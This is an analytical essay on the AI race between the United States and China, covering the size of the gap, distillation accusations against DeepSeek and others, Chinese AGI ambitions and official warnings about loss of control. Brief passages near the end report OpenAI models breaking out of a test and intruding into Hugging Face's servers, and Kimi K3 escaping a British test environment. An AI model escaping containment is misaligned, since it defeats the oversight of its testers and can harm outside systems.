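For AI itself, he compared how many universities in each country could train the necessary engineers. He set a low bar, counting any university with at least one researcher who had published at a top AI conference. In the June 2023 interview, speaking from memory, he said there were about 100 in China and about 400 in the United States. His written testimony gives 29 in China and 159 in the United States for 2020 and 2021. His error weakened his own case, because the written figures give the United States a lead of more than five to one, compared with about four to one in the interview.

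A bigger problem is that much of Ding's evidence was old. The communications ranking dates from 2017 and his cloud computing figures from 2018. They show how well China spread earlier technologies, but AI may not spread the same way. Ding grants that China adopted mobile payments very quickly, because consumers needed few new skills to use them. He expected AI to spread more like industrial robots and cloud computing, which require more skill. A chatbot seems closer to mobile payments, though an AI system that runs a factory is closer to industrial robots.

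In 2023 he predicted that Beijing would soften its draft rules on generative AI, and it did so the next month. But he was wrong to think censorship would still be such a burden that Chinese companies would concentrate on business software instead of consumer chatbots. ByteDance's chatbot Doubao had 155 million weekly users by June 2026, according to Huxiu's *中美大模型2026年差距判断* (2026), a Chinese comparison of Chinese and American models.

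He also said that open-source methods, which speed up diffusion, "aren't available to Chinese companies right now". He was describing 2023, not forecasting, but he used the point to explain why diffusion would be slow. According to Huxiu, Chinese models have since made up about 41% of a year's downloads on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models. In the testimony *Chinese Acquisition of AI Technology*, CSET researcher Lohn (2026) says American companies have lost the lead in open models to Chinese ones.

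The expectation that matters most to Ding's theory is that Chinese businesses will adopt AI slowly, and neither figure tests it. Doubao's users are mostly consumers, and Hugging Face counts downloads by developers anywhere in the world. Ding's later essay quotes a Chinese technology outlet's finding that many companies "do not really use large models", but he adds that serious use was still rare in other countries too, which leaves his central claim open.

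Ding has since revised his view of Chinese innovation, but not of diffusion. The essay concedes that Chinese labs have become more competitive at the frontier. In December 2024 he said that the shortage of good Chinese training text had become less of a handicap because the labs now also train on English. He still expected AI to take decades to transform the economy, and he relied on the same history of electricity when he responded to Anthropic's 2028 scenarios.

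### Whether fear of China is a reason to avoid regulation

Toner, Xiao and Ding wrote their 2023 article partly to answer people who said that regulating American AI would let China race ahead. They argued that China was years behind for reasons American regulation would not remove. Chinese labs waited for Western ones to open new lines of research, worked under censorship, lacked good training data and depended on foreign chips. Of the Chinese models they studied, 17 used Nvidia chips and only three used Chinese ones. Ding told the Senate that the claim about China racing ahead did "not hold water" and should not get in the way of sensible guardrails.

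Several of these premises have weakened. The gap is now a matter of months, and Ding himself says the data problem has faded. Censorship has not stopped Chinese chatbots from reaching a mass market, and it may matter even less if Zhang is right that Beijing normally regulates young industries lightly. The premise that China lacks enough advanced chips has held up best.

The conclusion still holds for some regulations but not for others. America could adopt almost any reasonable rule and stay ahead if it led by two years, but a rule that delayed every new model by a month would use up a third of a three-month lead. The 2023 argument therefore no longer supports lengthy testing before release. Requirements to report accidents or publish safety plans take almost no time, so the case for them never depended on a large lead.

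Many hawks now say that Chinese labs keep up by copying American models through distillation. If they are right, delaying an American release also delays the Chinese copy, and the gap need not shrink. This makes it harder to argue both that Chinese progress depends on distillation and that any pause for testing would give China the lead.

### DeepSeek as a test

American dominance in AI "felt like a sure thing" before DeepSeek released R1, according to GZERO Media's *Is DeepSeek the next US national security threat?*. People who tracked Chinese models had less reason to be surprised. DeepSeek's previous model, V3, had nearly matched OpenAI's GPT-4o in December 2024, scoring 94.1 against 95.5 on a composite of four benchmarks in SemiAnalysis' *Are Open Models Catching Up?*. Much of the shock was about DeepSeek's reported training cost of under $6 million. DeepSeek's paper on V3 stated that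 this figure covered only the final training run and excluded earlier research, but many readers missed that limit, and critics called the figure dishonest.

The House Select Committee's *DeepSeek Unmasked* (April 2025) made four findings. The first two were that DeepSeek sent Americans' data to China through infrastructure connected to a company the US government designates as a Chinese military company, and that DeepSeek manipulated answers to suit Party propaganda, as Chinese law requires. Taipei Times (2025) reports the committee's figure for manipulated answers as up to 85% of responses, presumably on politically sensitive questions. These findings concern DeepSeek's conduct and provide little evidence about China's AI strength.

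The other two findings do bear on China's AI strength, and the committee hedged both. It considered it "highly likely" that DeepSeek had used unlawful distillation. Its evidence, as CyberScoop describes it, came largely from DeepSeek's American competitors. Industry leaders said DeepSeek employees had used aliases to buy "dozens" of accounts for American models, and an unnamed OpenAI executive wrote that the company had caught them in an internal review extracting the model's reasoning. Just Security reports that Microsoft's security researchers also saw people allegedly tied to DeepSeek taking large amounts of data from OpenAI in 2024, though Microsoft is a major investor in OpenAI.

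The last finding was that DeepSeek "appears" to use Nvidia chips and "reportedly" has tens of thousands that America bars from export to China. Nvidia replied that it follows export rules "to the letter", according to Claims Journal's *DeepSeek Poses 'Profound' Security Threat, US House Panel Claims* (2025). The committee had hedged its finding on distillation, but in a press release the same day, *Moolenaar, Krishnamoorthi Unveil Explosive Report on Chinese AI Firm DeepSeek* (2025), it stated as fact that DeepSeek had trained its model on unlawfully obtained material.

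Critics have mostly questioned how much distillation explains and whether American companies are in a position to complain, but neither objection shows that DeepSeek did not distill. CyberScoop, like Ding, pointed out that people are suing OpenAI and its American rivals for taking their work without permission. CNA's *Beijing says US firms train AI models on Chinese examples* (2026) reports that, according to China's commerce ministry, many American companies have distilled Chinese models too.

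### How much distillation explains

The accusation had grown much larger by September 2026. In a joint advisory, three US security agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI (2026), said that DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI had extracted billions of tokens (the fragments of words that models process) from American models, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. The agencies called distillation the "critical core" of the companies' AI development.

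The agencies inferred this from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns. Scale is good evidence that the companies valued the data, but it does not show how good their models would have been without it. The agencies also list GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled for R1 and V3 between late 2024 and mid-2025, but OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025 and Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4.5 that September, months after R1. The agencies may have meant later versions of R1 and V3, but the dates would still be wrong.

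They also say Moonshot used a significant amount of data from Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 to train K3. By Raschka's dates, Fable 5 came out in June 2026, only weeks before K3. Moonshot had enough time to fine-tune K3 on Fable 5's answers, but hardly enough to build the whole model from them.

Mahmood (2026), in *China's Illicit Campaign to Steal and Subvert American AI Technology*, makes the best argument that distillation matters a great deal. He directs AI policy at the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to the Trump administration. He told the House committee that Chinese models have stayed about seven months behind American ones, and that independent work would be very unlikely to produce such a steady lag. But labs that read the same research and copy proven methods might also trail by a steady interval. He also writes that DeepSeek probably took only a few thousand samples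 in its first campaign, while Anthropic counted over 16 million exchanges in later campaigns. If a few thousand samples were enough for R1, DeepSeek's engineers must have done most of the work.

Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents for *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (AsiaOne, 2026). In one case, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from an OpenAI model and turned them into 10,750 examples for training an Alibaba model, a technique called distillation. They warned that relying too much on it could stifle original work. A US official told Reuters that Washington considers distillation the main reason the gap has narrowed. Two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design. The public evidence shows that distillation is widespread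 and useful, but not whether it is the main reason the gap has narrowed.

Hawks now rate China's independent strength lower than they did in 2021, but they are no less worried about China. In 2021 the NSCAI commissioners said China had the might and talent to overtake America. Mahmood writes that "its ambitions outstrip its abilities" and lists capital, talent and semiconductors as its weaknesses.

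### The gap at the end of 2026

Moonshot's next model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 64 days behind when its weights became public on November 4, 2026. By December 3 it was 93 days behind, because Moonshot had released nothing better. It scored 337 on the index Raschka uses, compared with 368 for the leader, Claude Fable 5.2. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 177 days behind.

Other measures give larger gaps. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, finds that the best open-weight models have been four months behind on average since January 2026. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* puts the lag on cybersecurity at six to seven months. *How far behind are open models?* found that open models were four to six months behind on public benchmarks and eight to ten months behind on private ones. Developers can tune a model for tests they have seen,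 so the private figures are probably closer to real ability. Huxiu's comparison fits this, since it rates Chinese models close to American ones on short tasks but much less reliable on long programming jobs.

Most of these figures compare open-weight models with proprietary ones, which is not quite the same as comparing China with the United States. They also leave out models that labs have built but not released. By these figures, China's best open models are between three and ten months behind, depending on the task. The United States still leads, but by much less than Toner, Xiao and Ding thought in 2023.

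Lohn told the USCC that American companies race to build the most capable systems, while Chinese companies try to reach the most users with free models that are good enough for many jobs. If so, a gap of this size matters less. Williams (2026) suggests in *China's Open-Weight Challenge to U.S. AI Leadership* that America's focus on frontier models could be losing ground to this cheaper approach. On that view, analysts who compare only the most capable models could underrate China even when their figures are right.

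### Military AI

Elsa Kania, one of the translators of the 2017 Plan, has warned since 2017 that the Chinese military hopes to use AI to leap ahead of the US military. In 2021, CSET researchers examined the Chinese military's published purchase records and found contracts for AI in areas such as intelligence analysis, autonomous vehicles and equipment maintenance. In 2024, CSET published a review of journal articles by Chinese defense experts, who reported serious obstacles, including poor data, too little testing and doubts about whether commanders could trust the systems.

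Hawks can reply that experts who want bigger budgets have reason to complain, and that journal articles lag behind secret military work. Both points are reasonable, and the 2024 review also came out before R1. But the same doubts apply to alarming evidence, since researchers may also exaggerate their successes to win funding.

More recently, Reuters reviewed more than 80 Chinese papers and patents and found military researchers working around the obstacles by using the outputs of OpenAI and Anthropic models to train smaller, specialized ones that can run without large data centers. ChinaTechNews.com's *Chinese military used OpenAI, Anthropic AI outputs to train their defence systems* (2026) reports that part of the material came from the Jamestown Foundation. The papers are good evidence of what the researchers are trying to do, but not that any unit has put the results into service. Ding's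 diffusion argument doesn't settle the matter either. He told Congress that it applies less to military power, where being first may matter more, although an army can also field a new system years before most of its units can use it.

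## What the evidence shows about Beijing's aims and its view of AI risk

Analysts have to infer Chinese leaders' aims from their conduct, and most conduct fits more than one aim. In ChinaTalk's 2025 debate on whether China was racing to AGI, the Believer cited a $47 billion state fund for the chip industry, and the Skeptic replied that a government with ordinary economic or military goals would want the fund too. Leaders can also conceal or change their aims.

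It also matters whose aims an analyst is describing. China's top leaders set priorities, ministries and provinces turn them into rules and budgets, and companies build the models. A founder's statement that he wants AGI is evidence about his company's aims, and about the leadership's aims only if the leadership funds or organizes the project.

### State money and scattered chips

The Believer's best evidence of state spending was a Bank of China program from January 2025, worth 1 trillion yuan ($140 billion) over five years. The Skeptic pointed out that this was $28 billion a year, spread over chips, robots, new materials and much else, while the planners of Stargate, an American data-center project, intended to spend $100 billion a year. Alibaba had promised $52.4 billion over three years, more than it had invested in the previous decade. That is about $17.5 billion a year, compared with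 the roughly $206 billion that Amazon, Microsoft and Google together spent in 2024.

Ministries had even smaller ambitions. The industry ministry named 通用人工智能 (which can be translated as "AGI" or "general-purpose AI") as a focus of a funding round, alongside the metaverse. The AI projects aimed for data centers with 1,024 AI chips, while American companies were building clusters of 100,000.

These figures show that China was not matching American spending, but they don't show whether it wanted to. The Believer argued that Chinese companies would build huge clusters if export controls let them buy the chips. The Skeptic answered that China had added an estimated one million AI chips in 2024, enough for several such clusters, but that their owners had scattered them across small sites and left many underused. He concluded that China wasn't building huge clusters because it didn't believe in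 AGI. That goes too far, because provinces compete to become AI hubs and would scatter the chips even if some leaders in Beijing believed in AGI. A safer conclusion is that nobody in Beijing had cared enough about giant clusters to overrule the provinces.

ChinaTalk's editors sided with the Skeptic most confidently on government policy, because they saw no clear evidence that senior policymakers expected AGI soon, and no central project to build it. Chan reached a similar conclusion in his April 2026 testimony. The lack of a central project is good evidence against the hawks' claim that the state is leading a bid for AGI. But Chinese companies could still be racing, since American companies race without a central project too.

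AI has probably become a higher priority for China's leaders since then. In 2025 ChinaTalk's editors described it as one of many technology priorities. In September 2026 Matt Sheehan told Thompson (2026), in *How China Thinks About AI*, that it was "far and away the technology they care the most about". But he added that China's leaders, unlike Americans, don't ask whether each new result means AGI is close.

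### What the companies want

Several founders had said they were aiming for AGI by the time of the debate. Liang Wenfeng of DeepSeek said "our destination is AGI", and Yang Zhilin of Moonshot called it the only meaningful thing to do in the next ten years. Robin Li of Baidu was more doubtful and said nobody yet knew how to reach it. Alibaba's chief executive, Wu Yongming, gave a commercial reason for making AGI his company's ultimate goal. He argued that wages make up half of the world's economic output, so AI that could do most of what people do would create the largest industry on earth.

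Wu has since laid out a roadmap that goes beyond AGI to superintelligence. According to Qian's *How China Hopes to Build AGI Through Self-Improvement*, Wu argues that AI cannot improve itself indefinitely on a fixed stock of data, because the data contains only what people have already expressed. As AI enters more of the physical world, it would learn from the results of its own actions, build its own training systems and redesign its own architecture.

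The leaked transcript of a closed investor meeting in May 2026 also changed some minds. According to Thompson, it showed that Liang was devoted to building AGI. Liang had already said so in public, so the transcript mainly showed that he said it in private too. That makes it less likely that he was performing for journalists or officials, though a founder also has reasons to sound ambitious in front of investors.

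The companies' work on self-improving AI is better evidence because it includes actions as well as statements. MiniMax reported in February 2026 that AI was writing 80% of its new code. The Shanghai Innovation Institute, a state-backed laboratory, reported a system that found more than 100 new neural network designs in two days. *中国人造出了那台“造AI的光刻机”吗？*, a column in the Chinese trade publication TMTPost, says that in November an AI agent called ForgeKernel rewrote a core piece of DeepSeek's software to run 9.8% faster, without human help and without consulting the original code. *Trump on superintelligence*, a blog post by jacquesthibs (2026), says that Zhipu (Z.ai) wants its next model to be "fully self-training". These are parts of recursive self-improvement, but none shows that a Chinese lab has automated the whole process.

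Martin Chorzempa, of the Peterson Institute for International Economics, described himself to Thompson as "an outlier" for thinking Chinese firms are more serious about AGI and self-improvement than most people believe. The evidence from 2026 supports him. His view doesn't contradict Chan's claim, which is about policymakers rather than companies. Chorzempa also thinks Chinese labs see themselves as fast followers who can borrow American solutions to alignment and security problems. Labs with that strategy want AGI but aren't trying to reach it first, whereas the race narrative depends on both sides trying to.

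### A route to AGI through robots

Qian, a researcher at the Oxford China Policy Lab, thinks Western analysts also miss Chinese work on AGI because they look for the American version, recursive self-improvement through software alone. Many Chinese scientists describe a slower loop, in which developers start with a model that handles text, images and sound. They add a "world model", which predicts how the surroundings will change after an action. Then they put the system in a robot, let it act, and use the results to train it again.

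Qian finds versions of this idea among company founders, university scientists and state-backed labs, and it has reached the leadership. Zheng Nanning, who thinks AGI has to perceive and act in the physical world, briefed the Politburo in April 2025. Qian also notes that the Five-Year Plan of March 2026 mentions 通用人工智能 separately from "general-purpose large models", which makes it harder to read the term as another name for a chatbot. She describes Beijing as "AGI-curious, not AGI-pilled", meaning interested but not convinced that AGI is coming soon.

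But the Chinese labs don't all agree on this route. DeepSeek shows no clear interest in robots, and outside China, Google DeepMind builds world models too. Qian grants that a chip shortage gives Chinese scientists a reason to prefer theories in which chips matter less. Yang Jianlei (2026) made one such argument in *人工智能越强，我们越需要什么*, published in June 2026 in Red Flag Manuscripts, a sister journal of the Party's theory journal Qiushi. He admitted that China still depended on foreigners for advanced training chips and was better at following than at opening new directions. He hoped the pressure would push China off the Western path of piling up computing power and onto one that used its factories and electricity supply.

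If Qian is right, the goals of AGI and diffusion partly overlap. A robot on a production line spreads AI through the economy, and it may also collect the data that its makers want for AGI. Counting official mentions of AGI doesn't show how much Beijing prioritizes it either, because relevant work may go by other names. Neither MiniMax nor the Shanghai laboratory called its work "recursive self-improvement."

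### Official warnings about losing control

Whether Beijing fears catastrophic AI risk is a separate question from whether it is racing to build AGI. Chinese regulators were the first officials to write about the danger in detail. AsiaOne's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026), a Reuters report, describes a safety framework issued in September 2024 under the Cyberspace Administration's guidance. The framework included the possibility that future AI might acquire resources, copy itself, become self-aware and compete with people for control. The September 2025 version added the possibility of a sudden leap in intelligence and a principle of "preventing loss of control". An expert commentary on the regulator's website linked that principle to threats to human survival.

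Those frameworks were nonbinding guidance. In May 2026 the regulator and other agencies issued more practical guidelines for AI agents. Under the guidelines, developers must get better at detecting, blocking and recovering from improper behavior, and users should keep the final say over an agent's decisions.

Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, ranks above the officials who write such guidelines, and he has different worries. In an essay of September 13, 2026, summarized in JRJ's *中国国家安全部部长：人工智能发展带来六大风险挑战* (2026), he listed six risks:

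- hostile forces using fake videos and automated accounts against the political system;
- AI-driven hacking, for which he named Anthropic's Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber;
- espionage and leaks of data;
- foreign monopolies over AI technology;
- disruption of social order and law;
- changes in warfare.

Thorbecke (2026) observes in *AI Armageddon Looks Different From China* that Chen did not mention human extinction. A security minister's job is to protect the state, so his list is better evidence of his ministry's concerns than of the whole leadership's. In April, Chen had named the great-power technology contest as one of six threats facing China, according to Trivium China (2026). This gives the hawks' view some support, because at least one senior official does see a contest, though he describes China as its target.

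Xi Jinping's statements are the most authoritative evidence but also the least detailed. At the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai in July 2026, he said AI should "always remain under human control" and called for laws, monitoring, early warning and emergency response. But he also compared AI to a fine horse that should run both fast and steadily. *让人工智能这匹千里马既跑得快又跑得稳* (2026), a commentary on Qiushi's website, repeats the comparison and says that stability without speed is stagnation.

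The strongest warning appeared in Qiushi on November 16. In *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战*, an article on the difficulties of governing AI worldwide, Qing Yuan (2026) wrote that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints. Qing added that during an "intelligence explosion", AI might develop goals that differ from what people expect, and might even threaten human survival. Jacquesthibs reports that Sheehan called this the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative outlet. Some Chinese readers take the key term, 智能爆发, more loosely, as an "intelligence burst", but the mention of human survival is harder to soften.

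The warning takes up one sentence of a long article, and the proposed remedies are much milder than the danger it describes would suggest. Qing Yuan repeated Xi's call for red lines and human control but did not propose slowing down. Because the great powers distrust each other, Qing Yuan recommended starting with "low-sensitivity" cooperation on subjects such as climate warnings, public health and disaster relief.

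Other official publications have been more restrained. In June, Yang had warned readers of Red Flag Manuscripts against treating AI as a kind of living being and called it a new tool of production. *加快构建安全可控的人工智能发展体系* (Zhang Hongshi, 2026), published in People's Daily on December 1, listed loss of control among AI's risks, but not a threat to human survival. Loss of control is now an accepted official concern in China, while extinction can be discussed in a leading Party journal but is far from being the basis of policy.

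Concordia AI, a Beijing safety consultancy, has cataloged Chinese AI safety policy, research and company practice since 2023 in its State of AI Safety in China reports. The reports can show that this activity is growing, but not that it would lead a company to delay a product. Concordia also has an interest in showing that the field is thriving.

### What the warnings have cost

Hawks reply that governments can easily say things they don't mean. This is a good objection, because a statement is evidence of a government's aims only if a government with other aims would be unlikely to make it. Almost any government would endorse human control of AI. Xi endorsed it again at the White House in September 2026, a day after speakers at the UN Security Council had used nearly the same words.

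The Qiushi article is harder to dismiss as diplomacy, since the journal is written in Chinese and mainly for Party officials. But it came out three days before Xi met Donald Trump in Shenzhen, and it criticized export controls that Xi wanted loosened. Beijing also hasn't accepted a slowdown, the most demanding response to the danger. Rao (2026), in *Beijing issues AI warnings but rejects US calls to slow development*, reported in September that Beijing had dismissed American calls for one while issuing its own warnings.

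China's enforcement record supports the hawks on loss of control, though not on regulation generally. Beijing was willing to delay Baidu's chatbot in 2023, but its rules then mostly covered chatbots' output. On dangerous behavior, Chinese standards allow developers to commission outside safety assessments, and the government has not proposed placing independent monitors inside AI companies, a measure Anthropic advocates. Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July 2026, and in August the model got around the restrictions of a test environment at Britain's AI Security Institute. If a Chinese regulator held back a model for behavior like that, it would be much better evidence of concern than another speech.

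The US-China talks of 2026 gave both governments a chance to make a small sacrifice. In September, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met Vice Premier He Lifeng in New York. Roytburg (2026), in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*, reports that Washington proposed a system for the two countries to notify each other of AI incidents that affect national security. The summit that followed added nothing to this proposal. According to Prescott (2026), in *Trump Had the Chance to Address U.S.-China AI Safety*, the new hotline may amount to Bessent and He phoning each other, and China had been noncommittal about anything more formal.

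China's hesitation is some evidence for the hawks, but the United States was hesitating too. Trump had not approved a formal hotline either. He had just told the UN that the United States rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI, and before meeting Xi he wrote that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China agreed. Since Washington made no firm offer, China's hesitation hardly shows that Beijing was insincere.

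The November meeting went slightly further. According to jacquesthibs, Trump said afterwards that he and Xi had agreed to "some joint guardrails", and Bessent said they had agreed that people should stay involved in military decisions. China's short account adds little detail. Neither government has published terms that would let anyone check whether either side is complying.

### Chinese replies to Western claims

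Chinese officials and scholars answer the race narrative in several ways. Some say Americans have mistaken China's priorities. Gong Ke, who heads a Chinese institute on AI strategy, says that getting AI to everyone matters more to China than the grand story of AGI, and Ren Zhengfei, the founder of Huawei, makes a similar argument. Their claim fits the record of government spending, but not what Liang and Wu say about their own companies. It also serves China's interest in making its rivals worry less and Huawei's interest in buying foreign technology again.

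Another answer is that the danger comes from America. In July 2026, after OpenAI's models broke out of a test and intruded into Hugging Face's servers, Zhong Yan (2026) blamed America's market-led policy and limited attention to safety in *谁来背人工智能可能失控这口“锅”？*, an essay on Qiushi's website. OpenAI itself called the incident unprecedented. But one company's failure is weak evidence about a whole country's policy, and Kimi K3's escape from its British test the next month showed that Chinese models can get around their restrictions too. Zhong does take the risk seriously, quoting the scientist Geoffrey Hinton's estimate of a 10% to 20% chance of people completely losing control of AI, alongside the opposite view of Yann LeCun, formerly of Meta.

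Qing Yuan and Chen add that American export controls split the world's AI industry and hold other countries back. Qing Yuan also argues that the controls destroy the trust that cooperation on safety requires. This argument is plausible, and American skeptics make it too. But Chinese officials would oppose the controls whether or not they harmed safety, so their opposition is weak evidence of how much they fear AI.

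### Signs that would favor each reading

More chips would be a good test of whether the Believer or the Skeptic is right. If China's supply improves, through its own factories or looser American controls, and Beijing pools the chips in a few giant clusters for its strongest labs, then the shortage had been holding it back. If provinces and companies keep scattering the chips while officials pursue adoption targets, the Skeptic was right about priorities. ChinaTalk's editors said they would reconsider if the government or major investors rapidly centralized resources and changed their tone in public.

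A ban on publishing the weights of the best Chinese models would be more ambiguous. It could mean that Beijing had begun to treat the models as strategic assets, or to fear what others might do with them. For the companies, the share of research done by AI is a better sign than how often executives mention AGI.

The best evidence of whether Beijing takes catastrophic AI risk seriously would be actions that require it to give something up. It could delay a leading Chinese model because of how the model behaved in tests, or pass a law that punishes companies for hiding such results. It could also use the proposed notification system to tell Washington about an accident at a Chinese lab. If Beijing hides a serious accident while continuing to publish warnings about American models, the hawks will have been right to distrust its statements about AI risk.
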